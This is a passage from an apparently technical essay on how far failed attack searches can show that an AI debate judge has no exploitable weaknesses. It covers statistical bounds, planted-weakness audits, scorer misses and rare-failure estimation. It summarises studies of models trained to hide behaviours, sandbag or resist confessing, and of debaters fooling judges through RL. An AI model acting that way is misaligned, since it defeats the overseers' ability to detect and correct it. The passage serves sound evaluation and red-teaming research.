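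Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a test of this kind on models they had trained to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, rather than on model judges. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, along with eight clean models, using only the models' predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. But the three audits of a model always agreed, so the 72 results contained no more information than 24 independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them, which gives 72/(1 + 2 × 1) = 24. The 95% interval for the detection rate is then 80% to 99%, while treating all 72 as independent would have given about 88% to 99%.

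GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. Many of the problems it reported across the study were real but small irregularities. About 15% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they couldn't find in the model.

Searches for hidden behaviour in language models have done worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs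 on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A single figure for d would hide this difference.

Human auditors don't always do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective in a language model, but a team at the UK's AI Security Institute did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The team examined five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly flagged the three that did not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified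 two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

None of these studies planted weaknesses in a debate judge, so a tester can't assume their detection rates apply to one. The rates ranged from 22% to 96%, depending on the target and the search.

### Are planted weaknesses easier to find?

The main objection to planted-weakness tests is that natural weaknesses may be harder to find, because planting can leave traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours and found clues to those behaviours in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such traces may make their models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour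 developed more diffusely. Traces in activations matter less for an attacker that sees only a judge's verdicts.

A harder problem is that testers plant weaknesses they can think of, and usually large ones. The attacker may well think of the same ones, especially if it is similar to the model that designed them. Liu and Yang planted large flaws, and their instructions named the three kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the reversals. Lyu and colleagues built one judge to accept every answer that ignored the required format, and RL began to exploit it by step 150. Against the judge with natural weaknesses, the unmodified model made no progress in 300 steps. A tester who had measured detection power only on the first judge would have greatly overestimated the search's ability to find natural weaknesses.

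Some evidence points to a bias in the other direction. Taylor and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to deceive auditors may be harder to detect than models that go wrong by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw crudely can hide it by damaging the rest of the model. One set of models had a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Their original training taught them to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reasons when asked, which made the rule harder to discover. In a second set, of 19 models, a common method for reading a model's internal states worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

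Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a model with a planted behaviour still has its general abilities and writes naturally. For a judge, the tester would check that each altered copy decides ordinary debates about as well as the original. The tester can also plant weaknesses of different sizes, using different methods, and report d for each. If the search finds only the large weaknesses, its failure to find any in the real judge is only weak evidence that the judge has no small ones.

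Known flaws in existing judges, like those Lyu and colleagues used, aren't artificial the way planted flaws are. But they don't represent all natural weaknesses, because they are only the ones people have been able to find.

The objection makes planted-weakness tests less informative but still useful. If a search misses most of the easy planted weaknesses, its null result on the real judge deserves almost no weight. Even if it finds most of them, its d may be lower for natural weaknesses. In the example with 34 recoveries, halving d would raise the posterior from 0.57 to 0.84.

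### Repeating the search

Repeating a search raises detection power only if the second run can find weaknesses the first one missed. If two searches with a d of 0.85 missed weaknesses independently, together they would detect about 98%, and two failures would lower v from 0.9 to 0.17. But if both miss the same 15% of weaknesses, the second failure adds nothing and v stays at 0.57. In Liu and Yang's audits, GPT-6 Astra missed the same single flaw all three times, so three audits per model found the same number of flaws as one.

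The formula still works for a second search if the tester uses the first posterior as the new prior and sets d to the second search's probability of detecting a weakness that the first one missed. The tester can estimate this d with planted weaknesses. If the first search missed six of them and a different kind of search finds three of those six, d is about 0.5, and failing to find a real weakness with the second search lowers the posterior from 0.57 to 0.40. With only six cases, this estimate of d is very rough.

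A second method can be worth using even if it is worse overall. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. But the agent identified deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the reports, compared with 17 of 64 without them. It identified concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs with the reports compared with 60 without. A tester who ran both versions separately would find more than by running either alone.

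### When the scorer misses a success

The search also depends on a scorer, the program or model that decides whether each attempt succeeded. If the scorer records a successful attack as a failure, the tester may wrongly conclude that the search failed. Suppose the attacker would find an attack on 95% of vulnerable judges, but the scorer would count it as a success in only 60% of those cases. The search's detection power is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and a failed search lowers v from 0.9 to only 0.79, compared with 0.31 if the scorer were perfect.

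*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an error of this kind. When the tests for a programming task accept a wrong solution, one remedy is to write a new test and ask a language model whether it rejects that solution. Running the tests settled 61 cases in which the model's answer was yes, and 30 of those answers were wrong. Anyone who relied on the model's answers would have believed that seven faulty tasks had been repaired, when only one had.

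Researchers often check a scorer for false alarms but not for misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested models that score whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful text. On average they did little better than chance, and their false alarms made many attacks look more successful than they were. But the people who supplied the correct labels saw only responses that an initial scoring model had flagged as harmful, so the data left out any successful attacks that model had missed. The scorers were also not reliably right when they agreed, so adding more of them may not help. Using a different type of scorer sometimes helps. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a scorer that compared meanings caught failures that word-matching rules had missed.

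A debate judge is easier to score on checkable questions because a program can compare each verdict with the reference answer, though the program may misread a verdict. Confirming attacks by majority vote also lowers d, because the vote discards arguments that win in only a minority of the judge's readings.

If the planted-weakness test uses the same scorer as the real search, the scorer's misses already lower d. A spot check is much less sensitive. Suppose a million transcripts contain 200 successes that the scorer missed. Someone who reads 1,000 transcripts at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. It would be more efficient to mix in transcripts of known successes and count how many the scorer flags.

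## What zero successes in many attempts can bound

Detection power is hard to measure, but a tester always knows how many attempts the search made. If every attempt failed, that number puts an upper limit on the attacker's success rate, under certain conditions. Red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find their failures, use the same calculation when a chatbot refuses all their harmful requests. The calculation also works for a debate judge, but the limit is less useful there.

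### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny if p is large, so a failed search is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would have given n failures less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

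(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 is close to 3/n, which gives the rule of three its name. After 300 failures, for example, the upper bound on p is about 1%.

The exact expression is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when some attempts succeed. For k successes, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer successes would have a 5% chance:

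Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains. With k = 1, the bound is about 4.7/n. One confirmed attack in a million attempts therefore raises the bound only from 3.0 to 4.7 in a million, although it completely refutes the claim that no attack exists. (Testers who want a two-sided interval put 2.5% on the right-hand side instead, which gives about 3.7/n for zero successes.)

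The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such searches would find nothing. The probability that this judge's rate is below the bound also depends on the prior, so it may not be 95%.

### What counts as one trial

In the running example, an attacker makes 2,000 attempts at each of 500 questions without a confirmed attack. The number of trials, n, could be a million, 500 or 1, depending on what the tester counts as a trial.

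| Trial unit | n | 95% upper bound | What it is a rate of | What has to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | Successful attempts by this attacker on these questions | Attempts, with the attacker starting afresh each time |
| Question | 500 | 0.6% | Questions of this kind on which 2,000 attempts would yield an attack | Questions, drawn at random from a stated population |
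| Campaign | 1 | 95% | Complete new searches that would find an attack | Searches, with nothing carried over between them |

The transcript bound on the average success rate holds even if some questions are harder than others, because unequal rates make a million failures less likely than a uniform rate with the same average would. It assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. The question bound allows learning within a question but not between questions, and it fails if the questions are too similar. If all 500 are variations on 20 templates, and the judge treats all variations of a template alike, n is effectively 20 and the bound is 14%.

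When an attacker learns throughout the search, the whole campaign counts as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last. Kaur considers counting these as a hundred trials the most likely way to misuse these statistics in the evaluator's favour. An RL run of a million debates is also one trial. To lower the upper bound on a campaign's success rate to 5%, a tester would have to run 59 separate campaigns and see them all fail, which would cost about $590,000 at $10,000 each. The campaign may still be the unit that matters most to a developer, because debate training is itself one long campaign against the judge.

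Testers sometimes want to apply the transcript bound to new questions as well. Attempts at the same question then provide less evidence, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which also applied to repeated audits, gives a rough correction, where m is the 2,000 attempts per question and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same question. If ρ is 0, the bound stays at 3 in a million. A ρ of only 0.01 raises it to 63 in a million, and a ρ of 0.1 raises it to about 600 in a million. If ρ is 1, all attempts at a question have the same outcome, and the bound rises to the question bound of 0.6%.

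Kaur warns that this correction is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each question its own success rate. For a ρ of 0.1, such a model gives a bound of about 120 in a million, a fifth of the rough figure but still 40 times the uncorrected one. The tester can't estimate ρ from a failed search, because every attempt had the same outcome. The estimate would have to come from something that varies, such as the share of the judge's votes that each argument won, or from a search of a judge with a planted weakness.

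Published results often don't make clear what counts as one trial. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 harmful prompts led to a response judged worse than a standard refusal, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. As Kaur points out, the card supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to a bad response. It doesn't include enough information to calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is what matters to users.

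### How much weight a clean result carries

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a company research group, also asks how far a clean result should move belief. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n trials without a failure, the tester multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

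Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. A clean result, meaning zero successes, gives the largest possible shift towards safety, and scoring or grouping the same results differently can't increase it. For example, AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean result on AdvBench gives a likelihood ratio Λ of 0.77, which lowers a 50% belief in the elevated rate only to 44%.

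A tester needs about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) trials to shift the odds by a factor of at least 1/τ. Kaur's table gives the exact numbers for r = 1/2, and the number of trials needed to keep the chance of zero successes below 5% if the elevated rate is the true one.

| Aim | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
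| Keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row a developer needs depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are O, then τ should be 1/(L × O). With even odds and an L of 100, τ is 0.01, which is the last row. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks, which have up to 2,100 prompts, are large enough for failures that occur about once in a hundred trials but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a result with no failures cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000.

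The million transcripts in the running example are enough for every entry in the table if they are independent. When each question counts as one trial, the 500 trials are enough only for the first three entries in the first column, and when the whole campaign counts as one trial, it is not enough for any entry. Counting an argument as a success even when it wins only a minority of the judge's votes would raise p, so the tester would learn more from the same number of trials.

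Kaur also compares a clean result with one that contains exactly one failure. The two are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and an r of one half. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence. When p is 1%, for example, a clean result shifts the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor of 14. A single failure also shifts them towards the acceptable rate, by a factor of 7, because the elevated rate would produce about five failures on average and the acceptable rate between two and three. When p is 0.1%, a single failure favours the elevated rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result, though both shifts are small.

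For a debate judge, this comparison is useful only to a developer who can tolerate some successful attacks, since otherwise one is enough to reject the judge. Kaur makes a similar distinction for chatbots, where testers can show that a model is capable of a harmful response by reproducing it, but can't show that it is incapable of one by collecting refusals, however many they get.

So far p has looked like a property of the system under test, but it also depends on the attacker, the prompts and the scoring rule. Kaur therefore restates the result using q₁, the probability that a search succeeds against an unacceptable system, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent searches fail, the evidence in bits is

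n × |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|,

where each bit halves the odds that the system is unacceptable. In one of Kaur's invented examples, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, and one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark that catches failures at a rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits, and if q₀ equals q₁, no number of them provides any. What matters is how well the search discriminates between good and bad systems, which an attack success rate alone doesn't show. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises a more basic question, under what conditions attack success rates measure a system's safety at all.

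If "acceptable" means having no weakness, q₀ is 0, q₁ is the detection power d, and each failed search multiplies the odds that the judge is acceptable by 1/(1 − d). Measuring q₁ requires a system known to be bad, such as a judge with a planted weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. If some weaknesses are acceptable, q₀ is harder to measure for a debate judge, because the tester would need a judge known to have few weaknesses.

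Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields. They include the kind of harm, the method of attack, the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt and their correlation, upper bounds with and without a correction for clustering, q₁ and q₀, the likelihood ratio, and the strongest claim the result supports. Other fields cover how closely the test resembles real use and how well the system resists rewordings and new families of attack. In the running example, the tester could fill in the counts immediately but would need further experiments to estimate the correlation, q₁ and q₀. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that gave the correlation.

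Kaur claims no mathematical novelty, and anyone can check the formulas by hand. The inputs are less certain, because the paper takes its failure rates from sparse published estimates and uses illustrative values for q₁ and q₀ rather than measured ones. It also compares benchmarks that measure different things. The most important limitation for a debate judge is that the paper assumes roughly independent trials when it concludes that rare failures are out of reach. An attacker that learns from earlier attempts might need far fewer than the formula implies, and Kaur regards this as the most important open question about the result.

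### Average rates and worst cases

All of these bounds limit an average over Q, the distribution of the attacker's transcripts. Let h(x) be 1 if transcript x is a confirmed attack and 0 otherwise. A million failures show that the average of h under Q is probably below 3 in a million. The strictest debate guarantees require h to be 0 for every transcript that the rules allow. Suppose one argument always fools the judge, but the attacker writes it only once in ten billion transcripts. The average is then one in ten billion, the maximum is 1, and a search of a million transcripts will miss the argument 99.99% of the time. More failures would lower the bound on the average without ever bounding the maximum.

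The average can also be very different under another distribution. In Kaur's hypothetical example, every failure lies in a region that the test almost never reaches and real use almost always does, so the failure rate is close to 0 in the test and close to 1 in use. A test result bounds the rate in use only under some assumption that links the two distributions. One such assumption is that trained debaters produce each transcript at most K times as often as the attacker did. The bound then rises K-fold, as with the judge's error rate ε, and reaches 0.3% if K is 1,000.

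*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimated how often randomly generated prompts made a model run on for 20,000 tokens or repeat itself endlessly. When a different small model generated the prompts, the estimate for the same target changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that this probability is a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, not of the model alone.

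A chatbot's developer can reduce this problem by sampling from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they saw after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation differed technically from the real product. The researchers acknowledge that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

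The analogy between red-teaming a chatbot and attacking a debate judge is weakest here. Most of a chatbot's users are not trying to make it fail, and last month's conversations are a fair guide to next month's. A debater in training, by contrast, is rewarded whenever the judge errs in its favour. There is no record of the arguments it will eventually make, and they will change in response to the judge's verdicts.

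Even a debater that argued exactly as the attacker did could win some debates by fooling the judge, and RL could then reinforce the winning arguments. Suppose the judge's true failure rate is 3 in a million, the highest that the failed search allows, and training lasts for ten million debates. About 30 of those debates will end in a wrong verdict caused by an attack, and the chance that none will is about one in ten trillion. If the true rate were one in ten million, the search would have had a 90% chance of finding nothing, and training would still produce one such win on average.

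To bound the expected number of these wins in N debates at c, a tester needs about 3N/c independent attempts without a success. For ten million debates and a bound of 0.05 expected wins, that is 600 million attempts, or about $6 million at the prices in the running example. The result would still apply only to debaters that argue as the attacker did.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Several research groups have tried to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. None of the studies below involved a debate judge, but a tester could adapt their methods. Each method depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution, the rare inputs that bring a system closest to failure.

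Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the queries that came closest to producing an unwanted behaviour. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour has never appeared. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and for the ten highest scores in the sample, they plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach each score. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it to larger numbers of queries. For a debate judge, p would be the probability of a wrong verdict on a given transcript, which a tester could estimate by having the judge vote on it repeatedly.

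Suppose that one transcript in 100 gives the judge at least a 0.1% chance of a wrong verdict, and one in 1,000 gives it at least a 1% chance. On the straight-line assumption, −ln p for the worst transcript shrinks by a third each time the number of transcripts grows tenfold. The worst transcript in a million would then have about a 26% chance of a wrong verdict, and the worst in ten million about 40%. The forecast passes 50%, the threshold for a majority verdict, before 100 million transcripts. A sample of 1,000 transcripts with no confirmed attack would therefore have been enough to forecast an attack at a scale that training might reach.

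In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the sample. The method assumes that the tail follows a straight line on this scale, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, which excludes attackers who adapt.

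Both assumptions can fail on real data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens whenever the sample lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, because the line then describes only the common kinds. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for each substance from a single instruction, which may explain why their forecasts were more accurate. A search for attacks on a judge has the same problem if the attacker uses only a few styles of argument.

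Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. A developer could try the same with a judge before freezing it, but new kinds of argument might still make the forecast wrong.

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. If the sampler writes an input with probability q(x), and the original distribution gives it probability p(x), each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. An attack that the sampler produces 10,000 times as often as the original distribution would counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), this worked for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one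 in 100,000. The models had at most four layers, and each method could run them only 65,536 times per estimate. To check the results, Wu and Hilton drew more than four billion random samples.

Importance sampling makes no assumption about the tail's shape, but it requires the sampler to reach the inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes it at least as hard as searching for those inputs. After a failed search, an importance-sampling estimate based on the same transcripts is zero.

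Later researchers have reduced the computation this approach needs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, and matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewordings could greatly change the probability of a harmful response, which for one request to the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. If judges are this sensitive to wording, an argument that fails in one form may succeed in another. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a sampler that learns to concentrate on inputs where a model tends to fail, and uses it to estimate error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%.

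Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of failure in stages. They start with random prompts, keep the tenth that come closest to failure, generate variations that are at least as close, and repeat. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, and with 3,700 queries they reached probabilities of about 2 in 10,000. They haven't validated the method for much rarer events. It also depends on near misses leading towards failures. If only the complete version of an argument affects a judge's output, the early stages can't identify which prompts are closer to failure.

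Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't require finding a failure. They recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each set of activations into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs as if the parts were independent. This turns n inputs into n² combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but in principle it can work where search is infeasible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

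The weak point of this method is its independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest outputs, while methods that search for inputs often return zero. Their own method uses stages like those of Eshra and colleagues but applies them to activations. It is accurate only if a fitted model of ordinary activations is also right about extreme ones. It often did better than the older method when overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally. When underestimates are much more harmful, as they would be for someone about to train debaters against a judge, the older method could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

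## Which arguments a search can cover

The estimates so far concern transcripts that a known attacker or model would write. Drawing a conclusion about other arguments requires claiming that the search was wide enough for its failures to be evidence that untried arguments would fail too. Kaur calls this requirement structural generalisation, meaning that passing a test has to reflect a property of the system rather than of the particular prompts in the test. A search's coverage is the set of possible arguments it gives information about.

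### What a million attempts leave out

Suppose a debater may write 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible arguments, and a million attempts would cover only one in 10³⁹⁴ of them. Almost all of these strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ arguments.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 999,900 ways to replace one word in a 100-word argument, so a search of a million attempts could try them all. There are about 495 billion ways to replace two words, far too many for the same search to cover.

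A search can therefore cover arguments it didn't try only if the judge treats them much like the ones it did. If wording never affected the verdict, one attempt would cover every paraphrase of an argument. A limit on how much each changed word can affect the verdict would also extend coverage. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of deciding correctly after a certain transcript, and each changed word lowers that chance by at most five percentage points. Then one failed attempt covers every variation with up to seven changed words, because the chance of a correct verdict stays above 50%.

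Language models have no obvious limit of this kind. The Meta researchers found that trivial edits can change even a frontier judge's verdict. Sometimes a one-word edit should change the verdict, as when a debater adds "not" to the disputed claim.

### When a failed search of paraphrases supports a wider claim

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study a simpler setting, in which an attacker rewords a sentence of financial news so that a classifier misreads its sentiment while a separate model still rates the new wording as close in meaning to the original. One successful rewording proves that the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed search proves only that none of the candidates it tried works, unless those candidates meet one of three conditions the paper identifies.

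All three make the simplifying assumptions that the possible rewordings are points in a q-dimensional space, that the attacker may move up to a distance η from the original sentence, and that the classifier's score changes at a constant rate in each direction.

The covering condition requires almost every permitted point to lie within a small distance δ of a candidate. The best candidate then achieves at least a fraction 1 − 2δ/η of the largest possible change in the score, where η is the permitted distance. If δ is a tenth of η, that fraction is 80%. When such a search fails, no rewording within 80% of the permitted distance can succeed.

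Under the density condition, a random sampler has at least some minimum chance of landing near each permitted point, so enough samples will probably produce a cover. With δ measured as a fraction of η, the number needed grows roughly as (1/δ)^q × log(1/δ). Ignoring constant factors, a δ of one tenth requires about 230 samples in two dimensions and 230,000 in five. It requires about 2 × 10³² in 32 dimensions, the smallest number of dimensions that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used for one of their models of rewording.

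The third condition avoids this growth by searching only along the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. Testing ten evenly spaced points along that line is enough to reach at least 95% of the largest possible change, in any number of dimensions. But the tester has to know the direction, which differs between classifiers.

A debate judge probably meets none of these conditions. If changing one word can alter the verdict, the candidates have to be less than one word apart, so a search must try every wording to cover the space. The results also concern only rewordings of one text, but a debater can drop an argument and write a different one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the density result excludes samplers that produce discrete text, so it does not apply to language models.

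Searching along the best direction is the most promising of the three. A tester with access to the judge's weights can calculate how the verdict responds to small changes in the judge's internal representation of a text. But the result holds only near that text, and following the direction may lead to a representation that matches no actual words. An RL attacker does something similar when each update moves it towards arguments that won more votes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the judge's worst error.

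An experiment with FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, shows how far an ordinary search can fall short. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari took 185 sentences that FinBERT had classified correctly and generated up to 40 usable paraphrases of each, with a median of 35. Trying four paraphrases per sentence changed the classification of about 11% of the sentences, trying 25 changed 31%, and trying all of them changed 39%. Nearly a third of the sentences that withstood four attempts therefore failed when every paraphrase was tried. Under the simplified theory, 97% of the sentences would be vulnerable. That figure is too high because the classifier responds less to large changes than the theory assumes, but the paraphrases also left most of the important direction unexplored.

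### What sampling can reach and what training can reach

Since language models don't choose words uniformly, the number of possible arguments matters less than the probability that the attacking model will write a successful one. Suppose an attack consists of 50 particular tokens, and the starting model gives each one a probability of 0.1 given the earlier ones. The probability of the whole attack is 0.1⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁵⁰. If training raises each token's probability to 0.9, the probability of the whole attack rises to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model writes it about once in 200 debates. Making each token nine times as likely makes the whole attack about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as likely.

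Selection alone can't produce a change of this size. If each sample has probability p of being an attack, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that N samples include at least one:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This is never more than N × p, so best-of-N makes any given text at most N times as likely.

| Probability of an attack per sample | N = 16 | N = 2,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
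| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.2% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Researchers describe how far best-of-N moves a model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the texts that the new procedure produces and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each one has become. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound for best-of-N:

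log N − (N − 1)/N.

The bound comes from the ranking. If no two arguments tie, selection makes an argument that scores higher than a fraction u of the others N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected arguments gives the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a cruder bound, which leaves out the ranking, is too high by (N − 1)/N for very improbable texts.

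With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 12.8 for a million. A tester can compare these values with the divergence of an RL-trained debater from the same starting model. If that divergence is 60, best-of-N would need more than 10²⁶ samples to move as far, so even a very large best-of-N search may have missed what the trained debater does. But some of the divergence may come from harmless changes of style.

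RL has its own limit, because it can only reinforce behaviour that has already succeeded. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that training picks up a new action only after it has succeeded in a certain number of groups of attempts. This number could be calculated before training and held across model sizes, learning rates and several versions of the training algorithm.

Whether training finds the 50-token attack therefore depends on how the judge responds to partial versions of it. If every additional token wins the debater a few more votes, the starting model will write the first one in one debate out of ten, and training will make it common. The same process then repeats for the next token. Even the fiftieth would appear about once in 1,700 debates by the time the debater had learned the other 49. But if the judge's votes change only when all 50 tokens are present,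 as they might if the attack contained the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the debater has nothing to learn from. Lyu and colleagues' small model had a similar problem because it almost never wrote the answers that would have fooled its judge.

Training can also miss attacks that sampling would find. Many RL algorithms make several attempts at each question and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average, so they learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that this often happens even when the model could succeed. If 256 attempts have a 90% chance of including a success, a group of eight still has a 93% chance of containing none.

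Experiments on ordinary tasks give conflicting results about how much RL adds to what a model could already do. The usual test gives the original and trained models the same number of attempts and counts the problems that each solves at least once. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where the task was to write formal specifications for programs, the trained model solved 33 problems within 256 attempts that the original did not, and the original solved one that the trained model did not. *KARL* (2026) reports that an RL-trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in sixteen. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified objective solved three problems that neither the original nor a conventionally trained model could. The original model also assigned a very low probability to these solutions.

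However, when *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts, the trained models' lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that training had mostly made rare answers common. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points. But with 64 attempts per problem, the share it solved fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, because it tried fewer distinct solutions.

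A few hundred attempts can't show whether a newly solved problem previously had a success probability of one in 1,000 or one in 10⁵⁰, so these studies don't show how unlikely a solution RL can find. They do suggest that an RL search doesn't necessarily find everything a sampling search would. An attacker that settles on one promising style may stop producing others that the original model would have tried. A tester is safer running both kinds of search and keeping transcripts from every stage of training.

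### Signs that a search was wide

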